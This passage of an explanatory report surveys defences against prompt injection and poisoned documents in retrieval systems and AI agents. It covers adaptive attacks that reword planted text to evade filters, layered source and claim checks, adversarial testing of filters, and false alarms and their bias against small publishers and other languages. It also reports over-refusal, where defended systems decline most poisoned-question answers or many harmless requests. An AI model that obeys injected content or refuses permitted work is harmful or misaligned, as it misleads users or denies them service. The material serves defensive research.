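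Defenders can argue that these tests are harsher than real life. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They let the attacker use a lot of computing power and, when testing detectors, see each text's score. Someone who publishes a web page seldom gets such detailed feedback. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a broader defence, because detectors are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

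The TriShieldRAG results also look slightly better when compared with what an attacker would achieve without a filter. The 56% success rate on Natural Questions is for texts altered to avoid the filter, but an attacker facing no filter would have used the original texts and succeeded 79% of the time. By forcing the attacker to adapt, the defence therefore reduced the success rate from 79% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA. The first stage alone would probably have reduced it to about 56% on Natural Questions, because the adapted texts would have got through but no genuine documents would have been discarded afterwards.

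Limiting the number of attempts can help too. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested a model that attacks agents over several rounds, changing its approach after each response. Its first attempt succeeded 0% to 1% of the time.

Such limits are less effective against an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the filter. Some attacks, such as the one Zang and colleagues demonstrated on agent memory, need no feedback from the target.

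Most attackers on the open web don't yet seem to make this effort. Google's scan found mainly crude injections, but SecurityWeek reports that the researchers expected attacks to grow in number and sophistication soon. A filter that stops today's common attacks is still worth having, as long as nobody assumes its success rate would hold against a determined attacker.

### Checks that use different evidence

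Operators can try to design filters that are unlikely to fail on the same texts, for example by combining one that evaluates the text with one that checks its source. An attacker then has to word the text convincingly and also get it into an approved source. Some texts will still pass both filters, such as the false comment about a waterproof camera on the manufacturer's own site.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a source check as part of a three-layer defence for a system that answered questions about British building regulations. The system searched the documents and also used an automatically built graph of terms and the relations between them. Planted texts changed the answers to 33 of 150 questions (22%) when no defence was active.

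In He's study, the first layer removed retrieved text from any document that wasn't on an approved list. The second compared relations in the graph with a table of official requirements, and the third checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Six of the seven possible combinations of layers reduced attacks enough to meet the target set in advance. An attacker who knew about the defences did no better than one who didn't.

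The low attack rates had two different causes and are not clear evidence that layering works. Every combination that included the third layer refused to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean data. In the main experiment, this layer never found that the evidence contradicted an answer, only that the evidence failed to confirm it.

The approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the setup used. It excluded unlisted documents whatever they contained and didn't detect false claims. This makes it hard for an attacker to get past the list by rewording text, provided the list covers every route to the model. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model through descriptions in the graph in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Planted text used the same route, so He recommends checking documents before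 indexing them to keep unapproved text out of the graph.

Mohanty and colleagues describe another design, Cordon-MAS, in which one model extracts the claims from each document and a second compares them across sources. The model that writes the answer receives only the verified claims, so persuasive wording in the original documents can't influence it. The design takes three or four model calls per question, and it could still accept a false claim if several sources repeat it.

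### Limiting what admitted text can cause

Operators can also plan for some hostile text getting past the filters by limiting the harm it can do. One example is the earlier rule that stops an agent from paying a firm based on a web page alone.

Suppose the filters miss 60% of the pages that promote the made-up firm ABC Travel Support, and the agent accepts the false claims in half of the pages that get through. Those claims then affect its advice in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of attempts. But if the program allows payments only to firms the user has already approved, none of these attempts can make the agent pay ABC Travel Support.

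The filters in Yang's study apply the same idea. They assume an attacker may already control the agent, so they check each proposed action before it runs. However, they only catch dangerous actions that someone has described, which is why the rules did so badly on cloud services. A list of permitted actions is safer against unforeseen attacks, but it will also block legitimate tasks that need an action not on the list.

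Limits can apply to answers as well as actions. RobustRAG, for example, gives each retrieved passage at most one vote on the answer. But no limit on the agent protects a user who acts on a false answer or approves a firm without checking it.

### Testing a filter before trusting its success rate

A fixed set of known attacks is a useful first test because it takes little effort to run and exposes the weakest filters. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's Gemini team tested several defences with attacks it had developed against the undefended model. A filter that passes such a test then needs testing by people who know how it works and can adapt their attacks to it.

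Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. In their competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded on every test in a selected set, while an automated attack succeeded on 69% of them. A filter's developers should also try to break it, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. Any published success rate should be accompanied by what the attacker knew, what feedback they received and how many attempts they had.

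Testers should also check the attack, because a weak one can make a poor filter look good. They should run it against the undefended system and confirm that it gets past the filter it was designed to avoid. Mohanty and colleagues scored every adapted text with the first stage beforehand, and would have stopped the test if any had failed to pass. Testers also need to try more than one type of attack. The best defence in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests let through 3% of requests in one type of attack and 19% in another, although the second used about a thirtieth as many attempts.

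Testers should attack the complete system and every other combination of its filters. Three filters have eight combinations, including the one with no filters. These tests would show whether one filter provides most of the protection, as in TriShieldRAG, or whether a filter makes the others worse. For each combination, testers should report how often the system refused to answer and how accurate it was on clean data, because a system that answers almost nothing could otherwise appear secure.

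A test with few questions can also give unstable results. In a trial of TriShieldRAG with ten questions, repeating the same test changed the attack success rate by ten percentage points. With 100 questions, the rate varied by at most 2.3 points. If a judge model scores the test, people should also check a sample of the results.

Even a thorough test can't prove that a filter is secure. If skilled testers fail to get past it, we learn only that they didn't find a way with the time and information they had. A change to the filter, the model or the documents is a reason to test again.

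## What does filtering cost when nobody is attacking?

Most of the text a filter checks is harmless, so filtering causes false alarms, delays and computing costs even when nobody attacks. In tests without attackers, the effect has ranged from no measurable loss to the loss of most of an agent's tasks. It depends mainly on the kind of text the filter checks and what the system does with text it flags.

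### A hundred poisoned pages in a million

Suppose 100 of a million pages are poisoned, and a filter catches 68% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the rates PromptArmor had on the memory attacks in MPBench. The filter would stop 68 poisoned pages and wrongly flag 9,999 good ones. The table shows results for the same filter when attacks are more common.

| Poisoned pages per million | Poisoned pages caught | Good pages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
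|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 680 | 9,990 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 6,800 | 9,900 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 68,000 | 9,000 | 88% |

A detector with an excellent test score can still raise mostly false alarms when injections are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained an injection detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. If one text in ten were an injection, 89% of its flags would be correct, but only 7% would be if one in a thousand were.

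Whether the filter is worth using also depends on what happens to the flagged pages. If the operator deletes them, it loses 9,999 good pages to remove 68 poisoned ones. Deletion is therefore worthwhile only if a poisoned page does more than about 147 times as much harm as the loss of a good page. That is plausible for an agent that can make payments, but less so for an assistant answering an obscure question, where the deleted page may be the only one with the answer. If 10,000 of the million pages were poisoned, the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

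Quarantine loses fewer good pages because the operator can still release them, but a page may be out of date by then. Human review saves more good pages but takes the most staff time. At a minute per page, checking all 10,067 flagged pages would take 168 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, to confirm 68 poisoned ones. A reviewer who sees 147 false alarms for every real attack may start approving pages without reading them closely.

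A filter that splits each page into short windows and flags the page if any window looks suspicious is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long page. If each window has a false alarm rate of p and errors are independent, the rate for a page with N windows is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows, where a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for the document. Windows that numerous must overlap heavily, so their errors are less independent and the true rate is probably lower. The operator still has to measure false alarms on whole pages.

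### Four memory defences and no attacker

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how four defences affected an agent with a long-term memory when nobody was attacking it. The agent read a conversation turn by turn and saved memories from it, then answered each question using the ten memories most similar to that question. Bhowmik tested the agent on the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard dataset, with 255 questions in all, and ran every condition three times. The accuracy figures come from the 200 questions that the conversations answer. The agent was supposed to decline to answer the other 55, and no defence made it noticeably worse at that.

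Three of the defences check each turn before the agent stores anything. Sanitization blocks turns that match any of eight patterns for injection phrases. Provenance checking blocks turns that didn't come from the user. Anomaly detection asks the agent's own model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whether the turn is suspicious. The fourth defence, a reranker, works at retrieval and asks the same model whether to trust each memory.

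| Defence | Removed | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 (includes zero) | 0% |
| Provenance checking | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 (includes zero) | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) | 4.5% |

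Nothing triggered sanitization because nobody in these conversations used the phrases it looks for. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's own, and provenance checking had nothing to block. In an agent that reads email and web pages, provenance checking would block all of that material, which could make the agent much less useful.

The study detected no loss of accuracy but couldn't rule one out. The reranker's interval includes a loss of 2.6 points, or 26 more wrong answers per thousand. Random variation was also large. Accuracy on one conversation changed by 9 points under provenance checking, even though it removed nothing, because the agent doesn't extract exactly the same memories each time. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain from anomaly detection as a benefit, because blocking even one turn changes the memories that the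 agent extracts afterwards, and two other statistical tests couldn't rule out chance.

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered the score by 4.4 points. However, the reranker condition mistakenly used a different model from the baseline, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

Accuracy also does not show how often the reranker withheld evidence. It removed at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the removals and left four uncertain cases to Bhowmik. They found that the content of the memory justified only two of the 50 removals. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory that was relevant to the question, though only three of those turned a right answer into a wrong one. The agent could usually manage without the missing memory, but an agent with fewer memories on a subject might not.

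The reranker probably made so many mistakes because it received only a short note, without the question or the conversation that the note came from. It also reassessed memories at every retrieval, and on average it hid each rejected memory 2.4 times. Bhowmik suggests giving it the question and the original conversation turn, but this would use more tokens and nobody has tested it. All four defences were simple versions of published ideas, and the study didn't measure how many attacks they would stop.

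### The AgentDojo detector

Filtering reduced performance much more in an older test. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of agent tasks, tested GPT-4o with a small injection detector from the company ProtectAI. Without any attack, the detector cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. It also cut the success rate of attacks from 58% to 8%, so an operator who faced serious harm from an attack might have accepted the lower completion rate. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model and the detector both date from 2024 or earlier.

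A false alarm had different effects in the two studies. In AgentDojo, one flag on any tool output stopped the whole task. In Bhowmik's study, a flag removed one of 150 turns or one of ten memories, and the agent continued. The studies also used different kinds of text. LoCoMo consists of ordinary conversation, while AgentDojo's tools return structured records such as transaction lists and calendar entries, which some detectors mistake for attacks.

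*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this still happens. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each AgentDojo task, with no attack and no language model, and passed the outputs to 15 detectors. The ProtectAI detector flagged 30% of the outputs. Tasks average about 3.5 outputs, so it would have stopped 69% of tasks. That is more than AgentDojo's own result implies, perhaps because Liu used a later version of the benchmark and replayed fixed steps instead of running an agent.

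PIGuard would have stopped 60% of the tasks. It gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score for an injection. In MPBench, it had wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts, so a low false alarm rate on one kind of text does not guarantee a low rate on another. The false alarms are partly due to formatting. When Liu removed the field labels from one set of tool outputs, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20% to 7%, and it still caught about as many attacks.

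Several newer detectors hardly ever raised a false alarm. One from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text that agents read, would have stopped none of the AgentDojo tasks and 1.6% of those in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. A filter can therefore catch most injections while raising few false alarms, at least against fixed attacks with recognisable instructions. Liu couldn't include closed commercial detectors, so their rates may be better or worse.

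### Delay and computing

Small classifiers add a delay that few users would notice. The one in *AgentRedBench* (2026) scans a tool's output in about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds for a language model that returns a one-token verdict, not counting network time.

Judges that write out an explanation take longer. The next three examples check an agent's actions instead of incoming text, but the delay also comes from extra calls to a language model. *StepGuard* (2026) adds 2.5 seconds to an AgentDojo task, or 7% of the total time. The judge in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which can approve an action, refuse it or ask the user, takes 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent itself takes 3.75. On programming tasks, *AgentBouncer* (2026) raised the average time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. An earlier system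 in the same comparison more than quadrupled both the time and the cost.

Operators can save most of this time by calling the judge only for doubtful cases. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), judging every action would add 2.4 seconds to a typical run, but fixed checks handle all but 3.1% of the decisions, which reduces the average delay to 0.07 seconds. Bin Munir and colleagues propose a similar approach for TRIS. Its first two checks together take about 12 milliseconds, and the slow third check runs only when their results differ, which happened on 21% of HotpotQA questions.

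Cost matters most for training data. *Our Own Jev* (2026) reports that a leading commercial model cost about $6.30 to judge 1,000 recorded sessions. If judging a web page cost as much as judging a session, the two billion pages in a monthly Common Crawl snapshot would cost about $12.6 million. A model with 4 billion parameters judged the same 1,000 sessions in 0.049 hours on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the whole snapshot would take nearly 100,000 hours. The quality classifiers that developers use are far smaller, which keeps the cost manageable.

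### Whose text gets rejected

A filter can have a low false alarm rate overall but a high one for a minority of pages. Suppose 95% of good pages are in English, and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of those and 10.5% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%, but a good page in another language is 21 times as likely to be flagged as a good page in English.

Two of Shire and Kim's detectors wrongly flagged about 25% of legal texts from the European Court of Human Rights, but only about 1% of financial texts and almost no medical ones. This supports the hypothesis in *PARSE* that legal language can set off a filter, but not its hypothesis that financial language can too. The 25% is a rough figure because one detector's rate on legal texts varied a lot between training runs.

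People who write about security are also likely to have harmless text blocked. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security and related subjects from public collections. The rate was 59% for prompts phrased like instructions and 25% for the others. The researchers chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. They then retrained the detector with 419 harmless examples they had written. False alarms on similar examples fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%, so a developer who tested only on home-made examples would have missed the problem.

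Other measurements from 2026 show that over-blocking is common but not inevitable. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its safety filter blocked 27% of harmless texts across its tests and missed 16% of harmful ones. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a filter called Granite flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three, while another, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a prompt meant to make a model more cautious. It stopped no harmful requests but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 8% to 39%.

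Some defences let a text through but lose part of it. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) gives the example of a customer review with a sentence that reads like a command. A translation should include that sentence, but a defended model may leave it out, and the rest reads so smoothly that nobody notices. SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, resisted 99% of the test instructions but preserved only 71% to 74% of the content that the task needed. Further training raised the share preserved in editing tasks from 47% to 83% while resistance stayed above 99%, which suggests that much of this loss is avoidable.

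Small and informal sources face several of these disadvantages at once. Quality classifiers score encyclopedia-style pages higher, models give more weight to popular sites than to reliable ones, and approved lists leave out anyone the operator hasn't heard of. A repair shop's blunt, ungrammatical post may therefore score lower than a polished page with the same facts, and the shop's owner may not know that a filter exists.

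A better judge model can reduce false alarms. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested models that look for phishing sites and found that strong ones rarely misjudged harmless, little-known websites, while the results for weaker ones varied. An operator who saves money with a weaker judge may therefore filter out more harmless pages from small publishers. The effect on other languages is harder to estimate, because Shire and Kim tested only English. Operators would have to measure false alarms separately for each language and type of source that their system reads.
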